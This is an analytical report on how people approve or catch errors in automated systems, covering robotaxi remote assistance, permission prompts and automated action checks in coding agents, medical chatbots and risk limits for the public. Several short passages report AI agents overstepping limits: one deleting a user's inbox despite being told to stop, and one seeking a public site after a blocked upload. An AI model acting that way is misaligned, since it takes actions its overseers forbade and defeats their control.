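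The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

In terms of the formula, the flagging worked and the approver erred. The NTSB doesn't explain the error. It seems unlikely that a slow connection gave the assistant outdated information, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raised as a possibility, because the stop arms were out when the car stopped and still out when it moved off. The prompt's wording may have contributed, because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. A "No" could have meant either that the assistant thought the vehicle was another kind of bus or that they didn't notice the lights.

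All seven companies that answered the senator said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office thinks the Austin event casts doubt on this. A car can overrule an assistant who tells it to drive into a wall, because it can detect the wall. But it has little basis for rejecting an answer about a school bus, because it asked the question when it couldn't tell by itself.

Waymo had recently fixed a different cause of the same behaviour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release from August 2025 caused some cars that had stopped for a school bus to start moving again, because it treated them as blocking the bus. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, eight weeks before the Austin event. That fix did not address the risk of an assistant wrongly telling the car that there is no bus with active signals.

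Waymo cars have continued to pass school buses since then. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case in Austin on 25 March. In November the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. It's unclear how many of them involved an assistant's answer. The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause for the January event. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

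### Permission prompts in AI agents

Approvers get far more practice with software agents than with robotaxis, because an agent may ask for approval before every command it runs. Software agents also produce much better data.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users both skip more approvals and interrupt more. It also looked at when Claude Code stops by itself. Only 11 percent of those stops were requests for approval, while 35 percent offered the user a choice between approaches. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, so its questions track difficulty to some extent. But a high *r* requires the questions to coincide with dangerous mistakes, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

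The surrounding software sends permission prompts whether or not the model is uncertain. If every command triggers a prompt, *r* is 1 and the outcome depends entirely on the person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts. This figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect approver would also approve 97 percent if 97 percent of the commands were harmless.

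Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study to find out what people catch. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. That makes *e* about 0.86, so if an agent asked about every dangerous command, about 86 in 100 would get through. If it asked about only a fifth of them but the approver always judged those correctly, 80 in 100 would get through.

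Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, but testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers working on real projects may be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace manual approval. Even so, developers would have to be several times more careful than the testers before anyone could rely on them.

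Approval also rises over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 28 percent in the reviewers' earliest tenth to 42 percent in their latest tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

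Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, partly because comments declined as approvals rose. But comments would also decline if the code improved, which is possible because the agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. In their statistical model, the change is associated with reviewers' experience and almost not at all with the calendar date, but the two increase together for any one reviewer, so they are hard to separate. The study clearly shows that scrutiny fell, but not whether it fell too far, because nobody counted the bad changes that reviewers accepted.

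Even a fresh and careful approver can't judge some requests from the prompt alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper examines 290 reports of file problems and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of those 105. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

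### When routine requests go through automatically

Users who tire of approval prompts often remove far more of them than they need to. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered an entire programming language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

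In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a second model checks each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. Given the same dangerous commands as the human testers, the model blocked 89 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the model allowed.

By those figures, adding a human check to the automated one would have helped little. The automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of them, or about 5 percent, compared with 13.6 percent of all dangerous commands. Using both checks would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The commands the software missed were apparently harder than most for people to catch too.

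What happens after a flag matters as much as the flag. If the software had asked the testers about each command it found suspicious, and they had answered as they did in the study, about 88 percent of the dangerous commands would have gone through:

0.11 + 0.89 × 0.864 ≈ 0.88.

That is no better than asking about everything. People would probably take a rare warning more seriously than the fiftieth routine prompt, so the true figure should be lower, but most of auto mode's advantage in this test comes from blocking without asking. Its weak point is therefore the return to manual approval, which Claude Code makes after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The person then takes over in the very sessions where the agent keeps attempting actions the software flags as risky.

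Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so differences between users or tasks could explain part of the gap. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he points to the remaining 11 percent and wants the results independently confirmed. A malicious software package could disguise theft as an ordinary step in running the tests, and Willison doubts that any version of the check could catch that. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

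People can also set rules in advance, which should let the system approve actions automatically on their terms. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

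The group with rules got fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18, but blocked only about 40 percent of the unrequested actions. The group asked to approve each action blocked about 60 percent, and the automated reviewer blocked about 54 percent. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them later. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't show why people with fewer prompts approved more of the unrequested actions. Setting rules may have made them feel protected. The result suggests that fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to more careful answers.

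### Evidence from medical images

Doctors who use image-reading software also have to accept or reject its suggestions, and researchers have studied their mistakes in more detail. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 of them wrong.

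| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after receiving bad advice. An approver's general accuracy is therefore a poor estimate of *e*, which depends on how accurate they are when the system is wrong.

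Software can also mislead by leaving something out. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied cancers that a detection program had failed to mark (*Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, 2004). Readers who used the program were less likely to find these cancers than readers who worked without it. Readers can in principle catch what the software doesn't flag by examining the whole image, but they seem to take the absence of a mark as a sign that there is nothing to find.

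Doctors don't always defer to software, however. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which radiologists reading chest X-rays gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the predictions as more independent of their own reading than the predictions were. Access to the predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses. These radiologists needed to know when to be sceptical, whereas the mammography experiment alone might lead a designer to conclude that approvers need more scepticism.

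Repeated help may also erode the skill an approver needs to judge the advice. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres started using software to highlight possible polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of these examinations in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4 percent in the three months after.

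Loss of skill could explain the drop, but the study did not assign doctors or patients at random. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so doctors may have been more rushed. The rate with the software's help was only about 25 percent, also below the earlier level, which suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed too. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though it is long enough to get used to waiting for a highlighted box. The study is weak evidence about how much skill doctors lost, but it is a good reason to keep measuring how they perform without the software.

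The best evidence in favour of AI advice comes from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that radiologists with AI support detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it. False alarms did not increase. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI support, though chance could explain that difference. Interim results had shown that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

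The way the Swedish clinics used the software probably accounts for much of its success. It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations with a score of 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. A high score therefore brought in another person, and a low score still left someone looking at the images. If *m* is the share of unflagged dangerous cases that this person misses, the formula becomes

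uncaught share = (1 − *r*) × *m* + *r* × *e*.

When nobody is watching a robotaxi, *m* is 1 and the formula is the same as the original. With *r* at 90 percent and *e* at 5 percent, a reader who finds half of the unflagged cases has an *m* of 0.5, which reduces the uncaught share from 14.5 to 9.5 percent. The reader's *m* would gradually rise if they lost skill, and it would also rise if they got into the habit of relaxing whenever the score is low.

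Dratsch and colleagues made nearly a quarter of the suggestions wrong to study what happens after bad advice, while the trial measured the overall result with software that was usually helpful. Some radiologists in the Swedish trial may well have missed cancers by deferring to wrong scores, even though the trial found more cancers overall. Neither result transfers directly to an agent's permission prompts, where approvers see a command instead of an image and have seconds to judge something they may never have seen before.

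### Better requests and safer defaults

People seem to think more when asked to approve larger decisions. Anthropic designed Claude Code's Plan Mode to show the whole plan before work starts, because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. Users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Part of the difference must be taste, since someone can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. A plan also can't list the commands an agent improvises when something goes wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end. A sensible combination is to have people approve the plan, then ask them again only when the agent is about to depart from it or do something irreversible.

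Once a request is worth making, the approver needs to see the evidence beside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common prompt in commercial products, a raw command on a single line, is also among the least informative. It also notes that products mostly reserve richer displays, such as a preview of exactly which lines will change, for file edits. A prompt to delete a folder could state how many files it holds, when someone last used them and whether a backup exists. The X-ray experiment supports this approach, because radiologists' diagnoses improved when they saw the patient's clinical history but did not consistently improve when they saw the AI's predictions. In the Austin bus case, two separate questions beside a close-up of the stop arm would have made a careless "No" harder to give.

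More evidence takes longer to read, so queues grow when one group of assistants serves many cars. Giving assistants more evidence therefore works best when the cars also send fewer requests.

Approvers can also record their own judgement before they see the system's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer first took no longer, and were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. If the advice is right 19 times in 20 and all errors are equally harmful, a one-point drop in the percentage of right advice people follow cancels out the benefit of a 19-point drop for wrong advice. An independent first judgement is therefore most useful where the system is often wrong, or where following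 a wrong suggestion does much more damage than ignoring a right one. It also gives a company a running measure of its approvers' unaided skill, which would have helped the Polish centres.

Finally, designers have to decide what the system does when no answer comes. Robotaxi companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that many of their vehicles pull over if they can't reach an assistant in time. Similarly, an agent can leave an email unsent. The default has to be part of the software that carries out the action, because the model may not follow an instruction. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and ignored her when she told it to stop.

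A default can also make some answers harder to give than others. The car in Austin was already stationary, and staying there would have caused a short delay. Waymo could let one assistant keep a car waiting at a possible school bus but require two to release it. As with a second monitor, adding a second assistant would prevent fewer errors than multiplying their error rates suggests, but it should prevent more if the second answers without seeing the first one's reply. Asking two people every question would be too slow, and a car waiting in a live lane has its own risks, but few questions involve children getting off a bus, so the rule would rarely apply.

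Refusals need as much thought as approvals, because an agent that is refused may look for another way to reach the same end. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead, which an automated check blocked. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between rejecting one action and ruling out an entire approach. Someone who refuses the public upload could then rule out every public site at once, and wouldn't have to recognise the next attempt after answering dozens of other prompts.

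## End users who receive what the system does

A robotaxi passenger has only booked a ride and, unlike the remote assistant who helps the car, has not accepted a job in operating it. End users typically have no training, no duty to watch, and an incomplete or mistaken understanding of how the system works. They may also be children, ill, drunk or asleep, and some services attract these users in particular. For example, many people take a robotaxi home because they have been drinking, and people with chest pain ask a chatbot about it.

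A safety argument should start by assuming that end users catch no dangerous failures, so that the system and the company's staff must handle all the risk. Users do catch some failures, but a company should count those only after measuring how often it happens. The company also needs data to support any assumption that users will behave normally. If one passenger in 500 leaves a door open (an invented figure), a fleet that gives 100,000 rides a day will have 200 open doors a day.

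### Passive and active users

A passive user, such as a robotaxi passenger, has little influence on what the system does. An active user supplies the input and decides what to do with the output. When someone without medical training asks a chatbot about a headache, they both describe the symptoms and interpret the answer, and either step can introduce errors even if the model has extensive medical knowledge.

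| How risk arises | Robotaxi passenger | Person asking a chatbot about symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on wrong output | Gets out where the car has stopped, into a cycle lane | Stays at home with a dangerous headache |
| Foreseeable misuse | Sends a young child alone | Asks the chatbot instead of calling an ambulance |
| Accidental interference | Covers a sensor with a bag | Leaves out the symptom that matters |
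| Being unable to stop or leave | Sits in a car that keeps circling | Keeps returning to the chatbot during a crisis |

*Foreseeable misuse* is use that the designers didn't intend but could have expected. The National Academies describe an international standard, ISO 21448, that covers both foreseeable misuse and situations beyond a system's abilities. Under that approach, a customer's misuse is a reason to change the design. For example, some Tesla owners hung weights on the steering wheel so that the car would respond as if they were holding it. In 2018 the US road safety regulator told the maker of one such device to stop selling it, but a camera that tracks the driver's eyes is a more lasting fix.

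Passengers can also be stuck in a car that is working more or less as intended. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number. Stopping for a person in the road is normally the safe response, but here it kept her there. A stop button would not have helped, because she needed the car to move. A man in Scottsdale, Arizona, had the opposite problem. In a video that spread in January 2025, his Waymo kept circling a car park on the way to the airport while a support employee on the phone tried to help.

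### Drivers who have a monitor's job without knowing it

The owner of a Level 2 car is the most worrying kind of end user, because the design depends on the owner to monitor the system and they may not realise it. A robotaxi company can select its test drivers, train them and dismiss those who look at their phones, but a car buyer gets a manual and perhaps a few minutes with a salesperson.

Many drivers misunderstand what partly automated cars can do. In a 2018 survey by AAA, the American motoring association, 40 percent of Americans expected partly automated systems with names such as Autopilot or ProPILOT to be able to drive the car by themselves. Experience doesn't reliably correct this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed about 600 regular users of three such systems, none of which was self-driving. *Habits, Attitudes, and Expectations of Regular Users of Partial Driving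 Automation Systems* (2022) reports that 53 percent of General Motors' Super Cruise users, 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

These percentages suggest that an average catch rate can hide two very different groups. They don't measure the catch rate itself, because people who say in a survey that they are comfortable doing something may not do it on a motorway. Suppose, with invented catch rates, that the 42 percent of owners who treat the car as self-driving catch 20 percent of its dangerous failures, while the rest catch 90 percent. The average is then 61 percent. Better alarms that raised the second group's rate to 95 percent would bring the average to only about 64 percent. Correcting the beliefs of half the first group, so that they also caught 90 percent, would bring it to 75 percent.

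### How much does the name matter?

Product names seem to affect what drivers believe is safe. In *What's in a Name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the same institute asked more than 2,000 drivers what would be safe to do while using five Level 2 systems, giving them the systems' names but not the makes of car. For Autopilot, 48 percent thought taking their hands off the wheel would be safe, compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the others. Autopilot was also by far the best known of the five, so some drivers were probably judging what they had heard about Tesla rather than the name.

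Singer and Jenness avoided that problem by using invented names in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020). They introduced 90 people to the same system. One group was told it was called "AutonoDrive" and got an introduction that stressed what it could do. The other was told it was called "DriveAssist" and learned more about its limits and the driver's responsibility. The AutonoDrive group overestimated the system more. Because the name and the introduction changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the name, but it shows that a brief, one-sided introduction can mislead people about what a car can do.

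Super Cruise users were the most comfortable treating their system as self-driving, even though its name suggests self-driving less than Autopilot's does. This complicates the argument that names mislead drivers. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, and they may learn more about their role from that than from any name. If so, renaming a system will have little effect on owners who find every day that nothing bad happens when they relax.

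Regulators have focused on product names, partly because misleading advertising is easier to prove than a user's mistaken belief. California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that it had adopted a judge's conclusion that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading. The judge wrote of an "unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Tesla had argued that the department had known about the names since 2014 and 2016.

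The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. The California DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to correct its marketing. *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (California DMV, 2026) reports that by 17 February 2026 Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and so kept its licences. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver has to supervise.

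A federal jury in Miami considered a driver's mistaken beliefs more directly in August 2025. In 2019, the driver was reaching for a dropped phone when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a parked vehicle and killed a woman standing nearby. He said he had trusted the technology too much and expected it to brake for an obstacle. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator. The jury found Tesla one-third responsible and awarded about $243 million against it. The case covered the car's design and warnings as well as its marketing, so the verdict isn't a ruling on the name Autopilot.

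A manufacturer could cheaply check what its customers believe about a driver-assistance feature by asking new owners, a month after delivery, who has to brake for a stationary lorry. It could refuse to switch the feature on for anyone who gets the answer wrong. The car's safety depends on owners knowing the answer, whatever the feature is called.

### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

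The best evidence on active users comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of model behind chatbots.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

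The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to use one of three models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Separately, the researchers gave the models the full scenarios with no human involved.

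Alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

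The transcripts help to locate the problem. The table shows how often each model came up with at least one relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the success rate fell from about 95 percent to 69 percent when participants described the symptoms themselves. A larger drop, of at least another 34 percentage points, came between the conversation and the participant's final answer, after the model had mentioned something relevant.

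Participants caused part of the first loss by leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Participants later supplied what was missing in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

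The second loss occurred because participants struggled to choose among the suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions participants wrote down, 38.7 percent were correct, so people were barely better than chance at picking the good suggestions. One participant explained that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

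For safety, choosing the right course of action matters more than naming the condition, though the drop from 95 to 34 percent in naming it got most of the attention. Someone who goes to hospital with a brain haemorrhage is better off than someone who names it correctly and stays at home. Users did only about 12 percentage points worse than the models alone at choosing a course of action, but the models alone were wrong in 44 percent of cases, so even perfect communication would not have made users safe. Participants in every group also tended to underestimate how urgent the case was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

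The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to play patients. Real patients know their symptoms first-hand and care more about the answer, but they may also be in pain or panicking, so they could do better or worse. The models date from 2024, and their developers have all since released much stronger ones.

This evidence suggests that companies can't avoid the expense of recruiting people by having a model play the patient. Simulated patients chose the right action in 57.3 percent of cases, well above the rate for human participants, and their scores only weakly predicted human scores. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated.

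### Do newer models solve the problem?

Andrew Bean argues that users shouldn't have to write the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. OpenAI says its current models are about six times more likely to ask follow-up questions than the version in the study, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

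*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a large Google experiment, suggests that symptom-checking agents are more accurate when they lead the interview. The experiment randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of an agent. One version let the user guide the conversation. The other four asked more questions, either from a standard medical list or of the model's own choosing. Among users who reported a doctor's diagnosis, these four were on average about 28 percent more accurate than the user-guided version. Letting the model choose its own questions worked about as well as using the standard list.

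These users had real symptoms, which makes the experiment more realistic than one with scenarios. But Breda and colleagues counted the agent as correct if the right diagnosis was among its top five, and they didn't test what users did with the list. Interviewing users addresses the first failure in the Oxford study, where the model didn't get the facts. But users given five possibilities still have to choose among them, which participants in that study did badly. A single recommendation about where to seek care, and how soon, would probably be safer than a list of diagnoses.

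A Chinese trial with 6,360 participants would be a closer replication of the Oxford study. It randomises ordinary people to current DeepSeek models or a search engine and then scores their decisions. Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes the plan to compare those decisions with people's own first guesses, with the model alone and with doctors. The results would show whether people benefit from models newer than those in the Oxford study.

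Newer models working alone still give uneven advice about how urgently people need care. For *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Marvin Kopka's team ran 22 versions of ChatGPT on 45 real patients' cases, ten times each. In HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, Kopka says near-perfect exam scores do not mean reliable advice for patients. Excessive caution sends people to doctors they don't need, but *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) also found the opposite error. OpenAI's consumer health tool recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies overall, including for some patients with a life-threatening complication of diabetes who were advised to see someone within 24 to 48 hours.

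That test used 60 written cases in 16 variations each. It shows that a company can't rely on the model to recommend urgent care when it's needed, even for users who describe their symptoms well. It doesn't show that half of all people with an emergency get bad advice, because it involved no human users and an exam-like format can change how a model answers.

### Long conversations, and what is only alleged

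Some harms may build up over weeks of use. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

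These are allegations, and individual conversations can't show how often such harm occurs or whether the person would have come to harm anyway. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate measures how many users are at risk, but not whether the chatbot caused that risk.

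*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the largest controlled study of longer use, found a weaker and more ambiguous effect. In the study, 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and the researchers randomly varied whether they used text or voice and what they talked about. People who spent more time with it reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with others. But participants chose how much time to spend, so lonely people may have used it more.

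A study of that size also can't detect rare, severe harm. If prolonged use led one person in 100,000 into a serious crisis, a study of 981 people would most likely contain no such case, while a service with a billion users would have 10,000. Neither the lawsuits nor the experiment can show whether the true rate is higher or lower. Health records linked to chatbot use, with users' consent, would be much better evidence.

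In the study of ChatGPT Health, messages telling people in crisis where to get help appeared unpredictably. They appeared less often when a patient described a specific method of suicide, even though doing so usually signals greater danger.

### Warnings and consent screens

Safety engineers traditionally use warnings only after trying to remove a hazard by design and then to guard against it. A warning works only if people read it, understand it and act on it. If 60 percent of people read it, 70 percent of those understand it and half of those act on it, the warning changes the behaviour of 21 percent.

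The usual disclaimer under a chat box, that the AI can make mistakes and users should check important information, also makes the user an approver without giving them any means of checking. Someone who asks whether their headache is a migraine or a brain haemorrhage does so because they can't tell the two apart, so they can't judge the answer either.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested a disclaimer and two other ways of discouraging blind trust on 400 people. Participants answered difficult questions, saw a model's advice and then answered again. The measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't improve people's ability to tell when to rely on the model. A general warning doesn't show which answers are wrong, so it can make people distrust good answers too.

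Expressing doubt about a particular answer looks more promising. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers included first-person expressions of uncertainty, participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. The benefit depends on the model sounding unsure when its answer is likely to be wrong. Once people had learned to take its doubt seriously, a wrong answer given confidently would mislead them more.

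Consent screens do even less to inform users. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 students to join an invented social network. Most skipped the privacy policy, and those who opened it typically spent about a minute on a text that takes roughly half an hour to read. Nearly all missed a clause in the terms of service that promised the company their first-born child. A consent screen may matter in court, but a safety argument can't assume that the person who clicked "I agree" learned anything from it.

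### Age checks and stop buttons

Asking users for their age stops only children who answer truthfully. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reported in 2022 that a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had one that gave an adult's age. Software that estimates age from a face or from behaviour is harder to fool, but it misses some children and wrongly flags some adults. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the software identifies 90 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of adults. It flags 45 children and 95 adults, and misses 5 children. The flagged adults will want a way to prove their age, which children will also try to use.

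Some children will get past age checks, so the ordinary version of a product has to be tolerably safe for them. Companies can reserve age checks for features where missing a child would do limited harm, and rely on the model's own behaviour for subjects such as suicide.

A stop button requires less of people than a warning does, because they need it only when something is obviously wrong. But they have to be awake, recognise the danger and be willing to overrule the machine. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues filled a building with artificial smoke to see whether people would follow a guide robot. All 26 did, although half of them had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Some may have suspected that the emergency was staged. Still, designers who expect passengers to overrule a machine under stress should test whether they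 do.

Using the button should also require as little judgement as possible. A passenger who presses "pull over" shouldn't have to know whether the next lane is clear, so the car has to choose a safe place to stop. But it may choose badly if its perception has failed, and the passenger in San Francisco didn't want to stop at all. Both problems call for a second button that connects the passenger to an employee who can see the car's surroundings and has the authority and controls to change its plan, rather than only listen.

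## Third parties who never chose to deal with the system

A robotaxi passenger can at least press a button or phone someone, but a cyclist in the next lane can do neither and may not notice that the car has no driver.

Third parties like the cyclist typically have no training, no warning and no way to stop the system. They also haven't agreed to the risk and may get nothing in return, so if the system harms them, they have a stronger complaint than a user would.

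As with end users, a safety argument should start by assuming that third parties will catch none of the system's errors, so all the protection has to come from the system and the company that runs it. Many pedestrians do look up and step back, but a company that counts on this is using strangers as monitors. It also can't count on people to behave safely. Children run, drunk people stumble, and adults cross outside crosswalks, a possibility that Uber's software made no allowance for in Tempe.

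### Are outsiders owed a stricter limit?

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the public a stricter limit than workers, at least on paper. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. Unacceptable risks are ruled out almost regardless of their benefits. Tolerable risks can continue if the people responsible keep them as low as reasonably practicable. Broadly acceptable risks usually need no further action. For the risk of death, HSE suggests these boundaries:

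| Yearly risk of death to one person | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The public limit applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". A worker gets wages and training, and can resign. Primatech's *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* (2012), a consultancy paper, adds as reasons for caution that the public's exposure is involuntary and that nobody controls where members of the public go. A neighbour may also be at home all day, and may be an infant or too ill to get away.

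These reasons support a stricter limit, but they don't show that it should be exactly ten times stricter, a factor HSE presents as a judgement. They also depend on workers having a real choice, and a cleaner who badly needs the job has hardly consented to the robot in the next aisle. That is a good reason to protect the cleaner better, but it doesn't weaken the passer-by's claim to the stricter limit.

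In practice, the limits matter less than the argument about them. HSE admits that they "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks well below them. In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death for British construction workers was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers and less than half the limit for the public.

The public limit would be far too loose for robotaxis. San Francisco has about 800,000 residents. If robotaxis exposed each of them to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death every year, they would kill about 80 people a year, roughly twice the city's total traffic deaths in 2024. A limit on individual risk protects the few people who live beside a dangerous plant, but it does little to limit the total deaths from a small risk spread over a whole city. HSE recognises that the total can be unacceptable even when each person's risk is low.

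HSE also treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. But that criterion covers a single event at a major industrial site. A faulty software update could cause 50 fatal crashes in different streets on the same day, and the criterion would not apply because each crash would be a separate event.

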